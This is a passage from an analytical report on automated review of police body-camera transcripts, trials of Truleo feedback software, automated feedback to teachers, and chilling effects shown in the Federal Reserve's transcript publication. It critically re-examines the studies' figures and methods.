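With word counts, anyone can see which phrases matter. In documented stops, officers more often give "the reason" and say whether the person is "free to go". Undocumented stops have vaguer language about searching, such as "check" and "you don't mind", and phrases that probably come from the person stopped, such as "nothing on me". A model that relies on protests is likely to miss stops of people who stay quiet. It will also miss officers who surround someone without saying much, since a transcript doesn't show where they are standing.

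Some of the phrases that predict an unconstitutional stop would be good signs on their own. They include "explain to you" and the offer of a business card, perhaps because officers explain more when someone objects. A supervisor who used the list as a guide to good conduct would discourage officers from explaining themselves.

### Poor transcripts and a possible conflict of interest

The automatic transcripts had a mean word error rate of 0.31 and a diarization error rate of 0.706. For every 100 seconds of speech, the software missed about 17 seconds, marked 28 seconds of speech where there was none, and attributed 25 seconds to the wrong speaker. The team calls this "largely unusable" for telling speakers apart.

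The team had hoped to correct most of the transcripts by hand, but the police would not let the audio and video leave the camera maker's online platform. Professional transcribers found the platform so awkward that many quit, and they corrected 341 transcripts. The team worked from transcripts throughout, without direct access to the recordings.

On the third task the model was right 87.6% of the time with the corrected transcripts and 81.2% with the automatic ones. The Stanford team concludes that better transcription is a promising way to improve the models, which may well be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. All 341 corrected transcripts came from the judges' sample, while nearly half of the automatic ones came from the monitor's sample, which is much harder. If the model were right 91% of the time on the judges' sample and 73% on the monitor's, regardless of transcript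 type, it would score about 83% on the automatic transcripts. The difference between the samples could therefore explain most of the gap. A fair test would run the model on both versions of the same 341 encounters.

Denerstein's *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor* (2026) lists Jennifer Eberhardt, one of the study's four authors, as a member of the monitor's team. That team supplied many of the labels, submitted the study to the court, and would probably use the software. This doesn't make the results wrong, and most of the labels came from the retired judges, but a group with no role in the case should repeat the test before the court relies on it.

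### What a targeted audit gains

The team tested whether the software would help the monitor's reviewers find undocumented stops faster. It ranked the 1,156 Level 2 videos by the model's estimated probability that each showed a stop, scoring each video with a version of the model that had not trained on it. It then compared the top of the ranking with what the reviewers had found.

| Videos reviewed | Number | Undocumented stops | Hit rate |
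|---|---|---|---|
| The model's top 300 | 300 | 109 | 36.3% |
| The remaining videos | 856 | 107 | 12.5% |
| All videos | 1,156 | 216 | 18.7% |

A random audit of 300 videos would find about 56 undocumented stops, so the model nearly doubles the number. According to the study, reviewers would have found half of the undocumented stops with a quarter of the effort, and the team repeats the claim on its website, *AI for Research*. The quarter compares 300 videos with all 1,156, but reviewing all 1,156 would find every undocumented stop. Reviewers would need to watch about 580 randomly chosen videos (108 / 0.187) to find half, so the model cuts the work roughly in half rather than to a quarter.

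The gain is larger for reviewers who stop sooner. With the model, they can find about 30% of the undocumented stops by watching about 130 videos instead of nearly 350, at a hit rate near 50%. The advantage disappears further down the ranking. One in eight videos outside the top 300 still shows an undocumented stop, so a monitor who watched only the top 300 would miss half of these stops.

The team suggests combining targeted and random audits. Suppose reviewers watch 150 videos drawn at random from the model's top 300 and 150 drawn at random from the rest. Based on the team's figures, they would find about 54 + 19 = 73 undocumented stops, about 30% more than the 56 found in a random audit of the same size. With the weighting described earlier, the estimate of the overall rate would still be unbiased and about as precise as the random audit's.

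### The estimate of 5,490 a month

Every video at the very top of the ranking, which the team describes as roughly the top 3% of the sample, showed an undocumented stop. In 2025 officers labelled about 183,000 recordings a month as low-level encounters. The study applies the same 3% to that total and estimates that 5,490 recordings a month have "a very high likelihood" of being undocumented stops.

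This calculation wrongly takes 3% of the archive. The unbroken run of correct predictions contained seven videos, which is 3% of the 216 undocumented stops but only 0.6% of all 1,156 videos. Taking 0.6% of the archive gives about 1,100 recordings a month.

Even 1,100 is probably too many, because undocumented stops made up 18.7% of the monitor's sample, while the judges found them in only 3% of low-level encounters generally. If the judges' rate holds for recordings, a month's 183,000 recordings contain about 5,490 undocumented stops. The study's figure for near-certain cases happens to be the same, so the software could reach it only by catching every undocumented stop in the city with no false alarms. In the monitor's sample, only 7 of the 216 undocumented stops ranked above the first false alarm. The same share of 5,490 is about 180 a month.

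Those 180 might not be near-certain either. The sample contained 940 videos without an undocumented stop, and none of them ranked among the top seven. But if the true false-alarm rate at that cut-off were 0.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 940 videos. Across the archive, that rate would produce over 500 false alarms a month, and only about a quarter of the flags would be right. The team also chose the cut-off after seeing where the run of correct predictions ended, which makes the result look better. The team calls its figure a rough estimate and says only further testing can show whether it holds.

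The precision formula gives a similar warning about the rest of the ranking. The model's top 300 videos included 109 of the 216 undocumented stops, a recall of 50.5%, and 191 of the 940 other videos, a false-alarm rate of 20.3%. At a base rate of 3%:

precision = (0.505 × 0.03) / (0.505 × 0.03 + 0.203 × 0.97) = 7%

The hit rate falls from 36% to 7%, which is still more than double the 3% of a random audit. With the stricter cut-off, which catches 30% of the undocumented stops, the hit rate would be about 12%, four times the random rate. So the software may offer a bigger advantage over random audits in the whole archive than in the monitor's sample, but reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms.

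The team plausibly expects higher hit rates in practice, because reviewers could watch only the highest-ranked of the many recordings. Level 1 encounters, such as taking a statement from a crime victim, probably also sound less like stops than Level 2 encounters do, which would lower the false-alarm rate. The monitor could check this with little effort by running the model on one month of recordings and having experts watch the top 300.

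A later figure also casts doubt on the study's estimate. *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026) puts undocumented stops at almost 10,000 for all of 2025. The study's estimate, which counts only the near-certain cases, amounts to 66,000 recordings a year. Low-level encounters in the judges' study had about three recordings each, so 66,000 recordings would be roughly 20,000 encounters, about twice Lau's figure.

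### How officers ask for consent

The study's second part uses a word search instead of prediction. The police department's guide tells officers to ask for consent to search in a way that gets a clear "yes" or "no", and to make clear that they won't search without consent. Its suggested wording includes "consent", "search" and "do you understand". The team searched for these words in the transcripts of 2023 stops where officers had reported asking for consent.

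| Heard from anyone, in any video of the encounter | Share of 1,770 encounters |
|---|---|
| "search" | 46.0% |
| "consent" | 12.7% |
| "you understand" | 20.8% |
| All three | 3.2% |
| "check", used in a request | 36.7% |
| "mind", used in a request | 16.8% |

Speech recognition misses some words, so the team checked its output against human transcripts for the encounters that had them. It had caught "search" in 80 of 93 encounters and "consent" in 4 of 6. After allowing for these misses and for sampling error, the team concludes that at least 40% of the consent searches did not include the word "search" and at least 75% did not include "consent".

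The second limit is less certain than it looks because it is based on six encounters. That is too few to rule out the possibility that the software catches "consent" only 30% of the time. If it does, the word came up in about 42% of encounters. Most encounters would still lack it, so the main finding would hold.

The counts also favor the police because they include words spoken by anyone for any reason. When the team read 50 encounters that contained "consent", they found officers using the word to request or confirm permission in 24 and a civilian refusing in 10. If those 50 are typical, officers used the word that way in only about 6% of consent searches.

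The earlier invented request, "Mind if I check the trunk?", contains both of the phrasings that worry the team. "Check" sounds quicker and less intrusive than "search", and it isn't clear what it covers. "Mind" makes the answer ambiguous, since "no" can mean "no, I don't mind" or "no, don't search me". In one real exchange, an officer used "mind" when asking to take a look, and the civilian answered, "No, I don't want you to take a look." If the civilian had stopped after "no", the officer could have taken it as permission. The team acknowledges that officers may soften their requests out of ordinary politeness.

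The most serious finding is that officers recorded consent in 51% of the encounters in which someone said "don't consent", "not consent" or "no consent". These phrases occurred in about 2.7% of all the encounters, or roughly 48, and the speaker was almost always a civilian. Some of these people may have changed their minds, or refused a search of one thing and allowed another. A reviewer could check by watching all of these videos in a few days. A plain word search may be more useful for finding such cases than any of the trained models.

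### Differences by race

In low-level encounters, the models' estimated probability that the encounter was a stop was 5 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic civilians than for white civilians and those of other races. The gap remained after the team adjusted for gender, borough and local crime.

One possible explanation is that the model had learned to associate stops with the way Black New Yorkers speak. In the training data, 57% of encounters with Black civilians were stops, compared with 30% of encounters with white people and people of other races. The team therefore trained a new model only on encounters with Black civilians, so that race could not help it tell stops from other encounters. The gap was still about 7 points for both groups.

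The team reads this as a sign that low-level encounters with Black and Hispanic people are more "stop-like", and suggests that some may have been detentions in practice. The first claim is reasonable, since officers may well speak in a more controlling way without crossing the legal line. The second is harder to defend, because judges or monitors had already reviewed the encounters in this comparison and found that they were not stops. A higher score is therefore a larger error relative to those decisions. If the monitor used the software to compare how often officers conceal stops of different groups, the larger errors for Black and Hispanic civilians would exaggerate the disparity.

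A second comparison, of undocumented stops, shows even bigger gaps. The estimated probability that a stop was unconstitutional was 17 to 27 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic civilians, or 12 to 15 points with a model trained only on Black civilians. But this model was right only 71.6% of the time on the judges' sample, and the team also applied it to undocumented stops from the monitor's sample without reporting its accuracy there. The retired judges, who assessed legality directly, found 21% of stops of Black people unconstitutional, 19% of stops of Hispanic people and 11% of stops of others. Doherty and Chen called their statistical analysis of race inconclusive because the sample had too few people from other groups.

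Consent searches have the same problem, with only 102 encounters in the white and other group. Officers gave Black and Hispanic people about 20% more commands. The study reports that Black civilians heard "mind" requests in 20.6% of encounters, compared with 15.3% for everyone else. Two-thirds of the encounters involved Black civilians, so these figures imply an overall rate of about 19%, not the reported 16.8%. They may be adjusted estimates. The difference was significant only when the team combined Hispanic civilians with the white and other group. In the same comparison, the clearer word, "search", was also about 5 percentage points more common in encounters with Black civilians, but the study's executive summary omits this result.

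The authors say that their results do not establish discriminatory intent, and that language alone cannot show that an officer detained someone. They present the software as an aid to human reviewers. They also suggest that patterns in an officer's speech could serve as early warnings in the department's programme for officers at risk of misconduct, but the study did not test how accurately the models rate individuals.

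### Since the study

In her letter to the court, Denerstein wrote that the models could help screen large numbers of videos for human review. Her later reports still rely on random samples and human reviewers. Denerstein's *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (2026), filed in June, found that 29% of the stops in a video audit from the third quarter of 2025 had no report, down from 47% a year earlier. That is 10 stops out of 35, so the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 45%. Reviewers had to watch 325 videos to find those 35 stops. Adding model screening to the audit could turn up more stops for the same effort and make the trend easier to see.

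In August the monitor reported that the department's special anti-crime units had again missed their targets. In 2025, 83% of their stops and 62% of their searches were lawful, compared with 94% and 79% for other officers. She also disclosed that the department's auditors had reviewed no stops by one citywide unit between March 2023 and March 2026. Brad Weekes, a police spokesman, told DeStefano that the department was still working with the monitor and had more to do. He pointed to meetings where senior officers question commanders about their units' stops. His comments concerned the August report, not the Stanford study.

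Two years before the study came out, lawyers for the people who sued the city argued in *Stop-and-Frisk Attorneys Respond to Monitor's Flawed and Misleading Report* (Center for Constitutional Rights, 2024) that officers are less likely to record a stop when it is legally doubtful, so missing footage may hide racial disparities. The Stanford models can't test this because they need a recording. According to the monitor's June report, nobody can estimate how many stops officers make with their cameras off.

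Better detection would also achieve little if the department ignored the results. In 2024 its auditors identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches. Eight of these led to formal discipline by a supervisor, and another 110 led to a negative comment in an officer's record. In February 2025 the police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, acknowledged in a memo that officers could not keep repeating the same errors without consequence.

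## Randomised trials: whether machine review changes conduct

Police departments bought body cameras partly because they hoped officers would behave better while being recorded. Researchers tested this in randomised trials years before software could review the footage, and the results were disappointing. Some researchers think this is because officers knew almost nobody would watch the recordings.

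### Trials of cameras alone

The police department in Washington, DC, randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear body cameras and 1,035 to go without. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock followed both groups for at least seven months. Their paper, *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, reports no statistically significant average effect on any outcome they measured. The Lab @ DC's *About the Results* gives the main estimates.

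| Outcome, per 1,000 officers a year | Estimated effect of cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded uses of force | +74 | −97 to +244 |
| Complaints from the public | +57 | −24 to +138 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −127 | −671 to +416 |

These intervals include a reduction of up to 97 use-of-force incidents, or about one a year for every ten officers. Officers from both groups attended about a third of calls, so officers without cameras often appeared on a colleague's video, which could have hidden an effect. But if cameras had improved everyone's behaviour, force and complaints should have fallen in both groups when the cameras arrived, and they did not.

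*A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation* (Huff, Katz and Hedberg, 2020) found more mixed results in Phoenix. Incidents in which officers turned on their cameras were less likely to lead to a complaint but more likely to involve an arrest or recorded force. They were also 5.5% less likely to have started on the officer's own initiative, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes. Cameras may discourage officers from approaching people, or officers may remember to turn the camera on when a dispatcher sends them to a call but forget when they act on their own.

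The randomisation should help to separate these explanations. Researchers can estimate the effect of turning a camera on by dividing the effect of being given one by the resulting increase in camera use. But in Phoenix, giving officers cameras had no detectable effect on arrests or complaints, so this calculation gives roughly zero. The findings about activated cameras therefore seem to depend on the statistical model's assumptions, and are weaker evidence than readers might expect from a randomised trial. The design was also complicated because 97 of the 144 officers whom the researchers first asked to wear a camera refused.

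*Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies. On average, complaints fell by 16.6% when officers wore cameras (95% interval 0.7% to 30.0%). Use of force fell by 6.8%, but the interval ran from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. The review could not determine whether complaints fell because officers behaved better or because people became less willing to complain.

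### Footage that nobody watches

Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University who has studied body cameras since 2014, said in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that police, prosecutors and communities often review under 5% of footage. In Phoenix, supervisors checked one randomly chosen video per officer each week to see whether officers followed the rules on turning cameras on. In Washington, each officer with a camera uploaded about 665 videos a year, averaging just over 11 minutes. Watching all of the group's footage would take roughly 145,000 hours a year, or 80 people working full time.

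If cameras improve conduct by making officers expect detection, unwatched footage should have little effect. This theory is reasonable, but the camera trials did not test it. Yokum and colleagues considered several other explanations for finding no effect, including that phones and security cameras already film the police. They looked separately at force used at night, when fewer other cameras could record it, and again found no effect.

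A proper test would give every officer a camera and vary only the review. Trials of Truleo, software that scores officers' language from body-camera audio, come close. Researchers had to run the software on the control officers' footage too in order to compare scores, so the groups differed in whether anyone showed officers the analysis or acted on it. Control officers who knew about the software may also have been more careful about their language, which would make the measured effect too small.

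### Two small departments in Arizona

White and his colleague Aili Malm led a trial in the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, which together had just under 100 officers. Officers were randomly assigned to the Truleo group or a comparison group for six months. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers in the Truleo group were more likely to earn "High Professionalism" ratings in both departments, but the differences were not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that pooled the two departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons.

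Such corrections matter here because the researchers compared the groups on at least six measures: professionalism, force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations. Six measures in each of two departments make 12 tests. If Truleo had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.4%.

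The trial was also too small to measure the effect on use of force well. Suppose each group had 50 officers, and officers without Truleo used force once a year on average. The control group would then have about 25 incidents in six months, and the Truleo group would need 12 or fewer for the difference to be statistically significant. In a single department half that size, the control group would have about 12 incidents, and the Truleo group would need 3 or fewer. A trial like this would usually miss a real reduction of a quarter, and any reduction it detected would probably look larger than it was.

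The researchers also suggest using Bayesian probabilities to estimate how likely it is that Truleo helped, rather than testing whether a result passes a threshold. A department deciding whether to buy the software may find that more useful. The Bayesian approach does not add any data, though, and with so few incidents the answer can depend heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand. The fall in use of force is a good reason to run a larger trial. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology*, the project also includes the Arizona Department of Public Safety, a large state agency.

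### Aurora and Richland County

Two larger trials took place in the police department of Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's department of Richland County, South Carolina. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026), published in *Criminology* in May, reports both. The researchers had preregistered the trials by filing their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

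Ian Adams, a former police officer who is now a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, described the trial's design to the crime analyst Jeff Asher on a podcast, *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*. The researchers randomly divided officers into three groups. The first worked as usual, the second had a dashboard that graded their previous day's encounters, and for the third, supervisors received the information and passed it on.

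The results differed between the two departments. In Aurora, which was under a consent decree (a court-enforced agreement to reform), officers showed substandard professionalism, such as threats, insults or profanity, in significantly fewer encounters. In Richland, which had no outside oversight, deputies were highly professional in more encounters, which mostly means they explained more.

Figures from these trials had circulated long before publication and can look like separate findings. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reported that unprofessional language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers between July and December. The newspaper took this from the researchers' executive summary, so its article is an early account of the Aurora trial rather than independent confirmation. Truleo's press release *Study* rounds the figure to "nearly 60%" and adds that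 professional behaviour rose by 82% among 180 Richland deputies. NPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) quotes the phrase "nearly doubled", which describes the same Richland result.

The newspaper describes the 57% as a fall over time among all 220 officers, but a trial's effect is the difference between officers who got feedback and officers who did not. If bad language had also fallen by 20% in the control group, for example, the software would not have caused the whole decline. The published paper's finding of a significant reduction is safer to cite.

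Adams and colleagues attribute the difference between the departments to their circumstances. In the press release, Adams says that the software can "raise the floor" in a department going through major reform and "raise the ceiling" in one that is already performing well. This is plausible, since deputies who rarely insult anyone cannot reduce their insults by much. But two agencies are too few to show that the consent decree caused the difference, especially since one is a city police department and the other a sheriff's department, in different states and under different leaders.

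The two results may not be as different as they look. Suppose insults fell by 50% in one department and 30% in the other, each with a margin of error of 40 points. The first result would be statistically significant and the second would not, but the 20-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. To show that the software works differently in different departments, researchers have to test whether the gap is significant.

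How officers received the feedback may matter more than which department they worked in. Adams told Asher that feedback sent directly to officers did more to increase explanations, while feedback sent through supervisors did more to reduce unwanted language. This comparison is more useful than the one between departments because officers were randomly assigned to a type of feedback.

The trials share a funder, which is a possible source of bias. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid for the Arizona study and, according to its *Evaluating Implementation & Impact of Automated Body-Camera Review on Officers' Professionalism*, for the one in Colorado and South Carolina. It discloses that it has also given money to Truleo and to local governments that wanted to use Truleo's products. University researchers ran the trials, and preregistration gives some protection, but a funder with no connection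 to Truleo would be better.

### When a product grades its own effect

In Aurora and Richland, the main outcomes were in the same categories that Truleo uses to grade officers. A higher score could therefore mean that officers treated people better, or that they had learned what the software rewards. Random assignment does not solve this problem. It ensures that the groups were alike at the start, but the feedback itself can change what a score means. In symbols:

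change in score = a × (change in conduct) + (change from learned wording)

Here a is how strongly the score responds to real changes in conduct. The trial measures only the left side of the equation, the change in score. If the score rises by 0.4 standard deviations and a is 0.4, conduct may have improved by a full standard deviation, or it may not have improved at all and the whole rise may come from learned wording.

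There is direct evidence that some officers learned the rules. Adams told NPR that officers earned points for professionalism by using more than 25 words to explain something, and that some said they were deliberately following Truleo's rules. In Arizona, White found officers "acutely aware" of what to say to get an automatic email of praise.

An officer can easily meet a word count without informing the driver. "I stopped you because your left brake light is out" gives a clear reason in ten words. "The reason I'm stopping you today, sir, is that I was driving behind you for a little while back there and I noticed something about your car" takes 27 words and leaves out what is wrong with the car.

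Adams asks whether it matters if officers improve without a "true change of heart". It probably doesn't for much of what Truleo measures. A driver who hears a clear reason for the stop is better informed, even if the officer gave it only to earn praise. It does matter when officers can say the words without providing the intended benefit, as with the 27-word explanation, or when they return to old habits once the scoring stops.

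By this standard, the Aurora result is more convincing than the Richland one, because an officer can more easily pad an explanation than fake not swearing at someone. Officers can still get around the measure by being contemptuous in polite words or by recording less. Recording less is easy to check for by comparing each group's minutes of audio per shift.

### Force, complaints and human ratings

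Truleo does not produce the records of force or complaints, so officers cannot improve those records directly by learning its scoring rules. However, there is little evidence on either outcome. The evidence on force is mainly the fall in one small Arizona department. The Arizona researchers also counted complaints, but they highlight the effects on professionalism and force. The larger trials, in Aurora and Richland, add little on force or complaints because their headline findings concern only professionalism.

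Both measures also have problems. In Washington, the force figures included only what officers themselves reported. Cameras might make officers report more of the force they use, which would raise the figures even if their behaviour stayed the same. Yokum and colleagues thought it implausible that this had hidden a large improvement in their trial, but it could matter more where reporting is poor. A fall in complaints is ambiguous because someone who knows that video exists may not file an exaggerated complaint, or may be too intimidated to file a true one.

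Human ratings would answer the question more directly if the raters didn't know which officers received feedback. In Virginia Beach, *Artificial intelligence in police research* compared TrustStat's ratings with human coding. A similar check on Truleo would need at least 400 encounters per group to detect an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation. Annotation cost $600 a stop in Los Angeles, and at that rate 800 encounters would cost $480,000, nearly twice what Aurora paid for a year of Truleo. A shorter list of questions would cost much less. Raters can also be swayed by a well-rehearsed phrase, so asking drivers how officers had treated them would be better still.

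Researchers could also use the three groups in Aurora and Richland to test the multitask model described earlier, if they measured unscored work such as how well officers resolved disputes or investigated crimes.

### Private feedback to teachers

Education researchers have tested automated feedback in settings where it carries no threat of punishment. *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied volunteers who taught small groups in a free online programming course run by Stanford. The software measured "uptake", how much a teacher builds on what a student has just said, for example by asking a follow-up question.

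All 918 instructors in the analysis could see their own feedback, but a random half also got emails reminding them to look. The reminders raised uptake by 7%. The researchers divide this by the increase in how many instructors looked to estimate that looking at the feedback raised uptake by 13%. This assumes that the emails worked only by getting people to open the feedback. If an email about listening to students by itself made some instructors listen more, the 13% is too high.

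Other trials have also found modest gains. The table gives the difference between groups, including the 7% from the online course.

| Setting | Topic of the feedback | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Online programming course | Building on students' ideas | Uptake up 7% |
| Online mentoring of high school students | Building on students' ideas, and talking time | Uptake up 10%, mentors' talking time down 5% |
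| Maths and science classrooms in Utah | Questions that probe students' thinking | Such questions up 20% |
| Tutoring with a live display of who is talking | Balance of talk | Students' share of talk up 13–14% |

The Utah trial is the closest to ordinary working conditions. *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers' Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied 224 teachers who recorded lessons on a phone app. Every teacher got a general report on each lesson, and a random group also got feedback on "focusing questions", such as "What do you think Kara means?" The trial therefore tested only the effect of the added feedback. Teachers opened between 53% and 65% of the emails.

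These trials also rely on automated scores, so they share some of Truleo's weakness, but the researchers did more to check what the scores reflected. In the online course, a teacher could most easily raise the uptake score by repeating whatever a student said. Demszky and colleagues found that simple repetition did not explain the gain, which came from more sophisticated techniques such as follow-up questions. The score also correlated with experts' ratings at 0.54, which is reasonable for comparing large groups. There was suggestive evidence that students completed more assignments and were more satisfied with the course, neither of which a teacher can improve just by learning the scoring rules.

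In the Utah trial, teachers asked more of the questions they got feedback on, but their other practices did not change, so there was no sign that the feedback crowded them out. The researchers had hoped that students would also talk and reason more. A police department could get a similar result, with officers giving more explanations but drivers understanding no more than before.

*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026), a more recent trial, found that feedback made tutors use more of the recommended conversational techniques and led learners to reason more, although the balance of talk between them stayed the same. The police trials most need to measure effects on the other person in the conversation.

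The teacher trials show that feedback can change how people talk without any sanctions. They do not show whether sanctions would strengthen or weaken the effect, because none of them compared feedback with and without sanctions. The difference between Utah's 20% and Aurora's 57% does not show that pressure works better. Insults are probably much rarer than classroom questions, so a small change in their number produces a large percentage change. The online instructors were also unpaid volunteers, many of whom had signed up partly to become better teachers, so they may have welcomed advice that a police officer would resent.

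Only the Aurora and Richland trials compared private feedback with feedback through a boss in the same workforce. Adams's account suggests using private feedback to build good habits and supervisors to stop bad ones. But a supervisor's involvement need not mean punishment. The police chief in Alameda, California, told NPR that he often uses Truleo to send officers praise, with a clip of the encounter attached. To find out whether sanctions themselves change conduct, a department would have to give all supervisors the same scores but let only a randomly chosen group use them in discipline or promotion.

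## Natural experiments and surveys: chilling effects

Review is meant to deter misconduct, but it may also have a chilling effect, in which people hold back from legitimate speech or action because somebody may review it. They might avoid things their institution needs them to do, such as objecting frankly in a meeting or making a justified stop that might look bad on video. The trials in the previous section offer little evidence on this, because they mostly counted insults, explanations and other conduct that the software scores.

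Both effects reduce activity, so the total alone cannot distinguish them. Suppose a police unit makes 100 stops a month before review begins and 70 afterwards.

| | Lawful stops | Unlawful stops | Unlawful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| After, if review only deters misconduct | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| After, if officers withdraw from everything equally | 49 | 21 | 30% |
| After, with some of each | 60 | 10 | 14% |

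To find out which of these happened, someone has to judge random samples from both periods by the same standard of lawfulness. Speech is harder to judge because courts don't decide whether a remark was worth making. Researchers can instead look at whose speech changed most and whether the discussion lost useful information. The best-known study of this kind concerns a central bank.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

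The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional reserve banks all join its discussions, and twelve of them vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes survived. Staff recorded over the tapes but kept typed transcripts. Most members learned this in October 1993, when Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

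Alan Greenspan, then the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used the transcripts to test this. The transcripts are unusual because they show how the same people talked when they thought there was no lasting record and when they knew there was one. The study compares roughly four years on either side of the change and follows the 19 people who were on the committee when it happened.

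In economic theory, members whom outsiders can judge may prepare more thoroughly, which the study calls discipline, but they may also avoid standing out, as in Prat's model, described earlier. Both effects should be strongest among people who have not yet built a reputation. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, once said that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to be "more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

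The structure of the meetings helps to separate better preparation from conformity. Members first present their views of the economy, which they have spent weeks preparing. They then discuss policy, and when Greenspan was chairman, he stated his preference first. Better preparation should therefore be most visible in the first discussion, and conformity in the second, where members already know the chairman's position.

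### Turning talk into topics

Some of the study's measures are simple counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. To measure content, it uses latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Nobody defines the groups in advance. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each statement is a mixture of topics:

p(word v in statement d) = Σₖ θ_dk β_kv

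Here θ_dk is the share of statement d that belongs to topic k, and β_kv is the frequency of word v in that topic. Suppose "prices" makes up 5% of the words in an inflation topic and 1% in a jobs topic. In a statement that is 60% about inflation and 40% about jobs, the expected frequency of "prices" is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%. The software infers topics and shares that would plausibly produce the observed words. Hansen and colleagues used 40 topics.

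The share of a member's talk spent on each topic shows how much of it concerned economic data and how closely it resembled the committee's average. The sum of the squared shares measures concentration, which is 1 for a member who sticks to one topic and 0.5 for one who splits time equally between two. The researchers also trained a model on hand-coded statements to estimate the probability that a member was voicing no dissent.

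In a topic model, different combinations of topics and shares can fit the same words equally well, so an analyst's starting assumptions affect the answer even with unlimited data. Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit (2024) prove this in *Robust machine learning algorithms* and rerun part of the Fed analysis under a wide range of assumptions. They find that topic concentration in the economic discussion rose by between 25% and 34% after 1993, so the direction of the change does not depend on the assumptions they varied. Hansen and colleagues found a much smaller rise for the same discussion, 2.5%, which was not statistically significant. The two studies used different vocabularies, and one treated each meeting as a single text while the other measured each speaker separately.

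### New members and experienced members

After 1993, members spoke about 30% more words in the policy discussion but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They used 45% more numbers in that discussion and 53% more in the economic discussion. The debate seems to have turned into a series of prepared speeches, much as Greenspan had feared. But the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interjections, and the economy was changing too.

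Hansen and colleagues therefore asked whether members with less experience changed more than their colleagues. Their regression is:

y_it = α_i + δ_t + ηE_it + φ(T_t × E_it) + ε_it

The outcome y_it is a measure such as the number of questions member i asked in meeting t. The term α_i accounts for each member's usual style, and δ_t for anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession. E_it is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, and T_t is 1 after the change and 0 before. φ measures how much the effect of a year's experience changed once members expected publication. Multiplying it by −20 compares a newcomer with someone who has 20 more years in the system. The table gives the result as a percentage of the average before the change, with "n.s." for results not significant at the 10% level.

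| Change among newcomers relative to veterans | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data topics | +24% | +6% (n.s.) |
| Statements made | −6% (n.s.) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (n.s.) | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | −5% (n.s.) | +9% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated probability of voicing no dissent | not measured | +3.5% |

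In the economic discussion, newcomers brought more data and raised subjects that their colleagues did not, which conformity would not explain. In the policy discussion, they interrupted less, asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower agenda, as would be expected from a chilling effect. According to the study, the pattern is evidence of both.

The evidence on dissent is weak. The 3.5% is only about three percentage points, and it was no longer significant when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40. They also found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used hand-coded dissent instead of the model's estimate. Of three ways to measure similarity in the policy discussion, only the one in the table gave a significant result. The falls in statements and questions are much larger, but a member who arrives with a thorough script may have less to ask.

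The researchers also ran a placebo test, pretending that the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion then appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost exactly as much as after the real change. Their statements and questions in the policy discussion appeared to fall by about half as much as after the real change. None of these placebo results was statistically significant, and the researchers attribute the apparent rise to noise. They may be right, but a test this imprecise can't rule out that newcomers' behavior was already diverging from veterans'. The evidence that newcomers used more numbers in the policy discussion is stronger, because the placebo estimate there has the opposite sign.

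To find out which effect was larger, the study measures influence in roughly the way Google's PageRank ranks web pages. Members score highly if their colleagues, especially influential ones, later talk about the topics they raised. After 1993, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4% relative to veterans', depending on the similarity measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably outweighed conformity. The result does show that newcomers' remarks became better predictors of the chairman's, but a newcomer who correctly guessed what he would talk about next would also score as influential, and experts in Prat's model conform by guessing what an able person would do.

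### Dissent that never reached the vote

Fed officials disagree far more in discussion than in their votes. This is ordinary professional disagreement. According to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), officials who seem to differ in their tolerance for inflation often differ instead over how many jobs would be lost in bringing it down.

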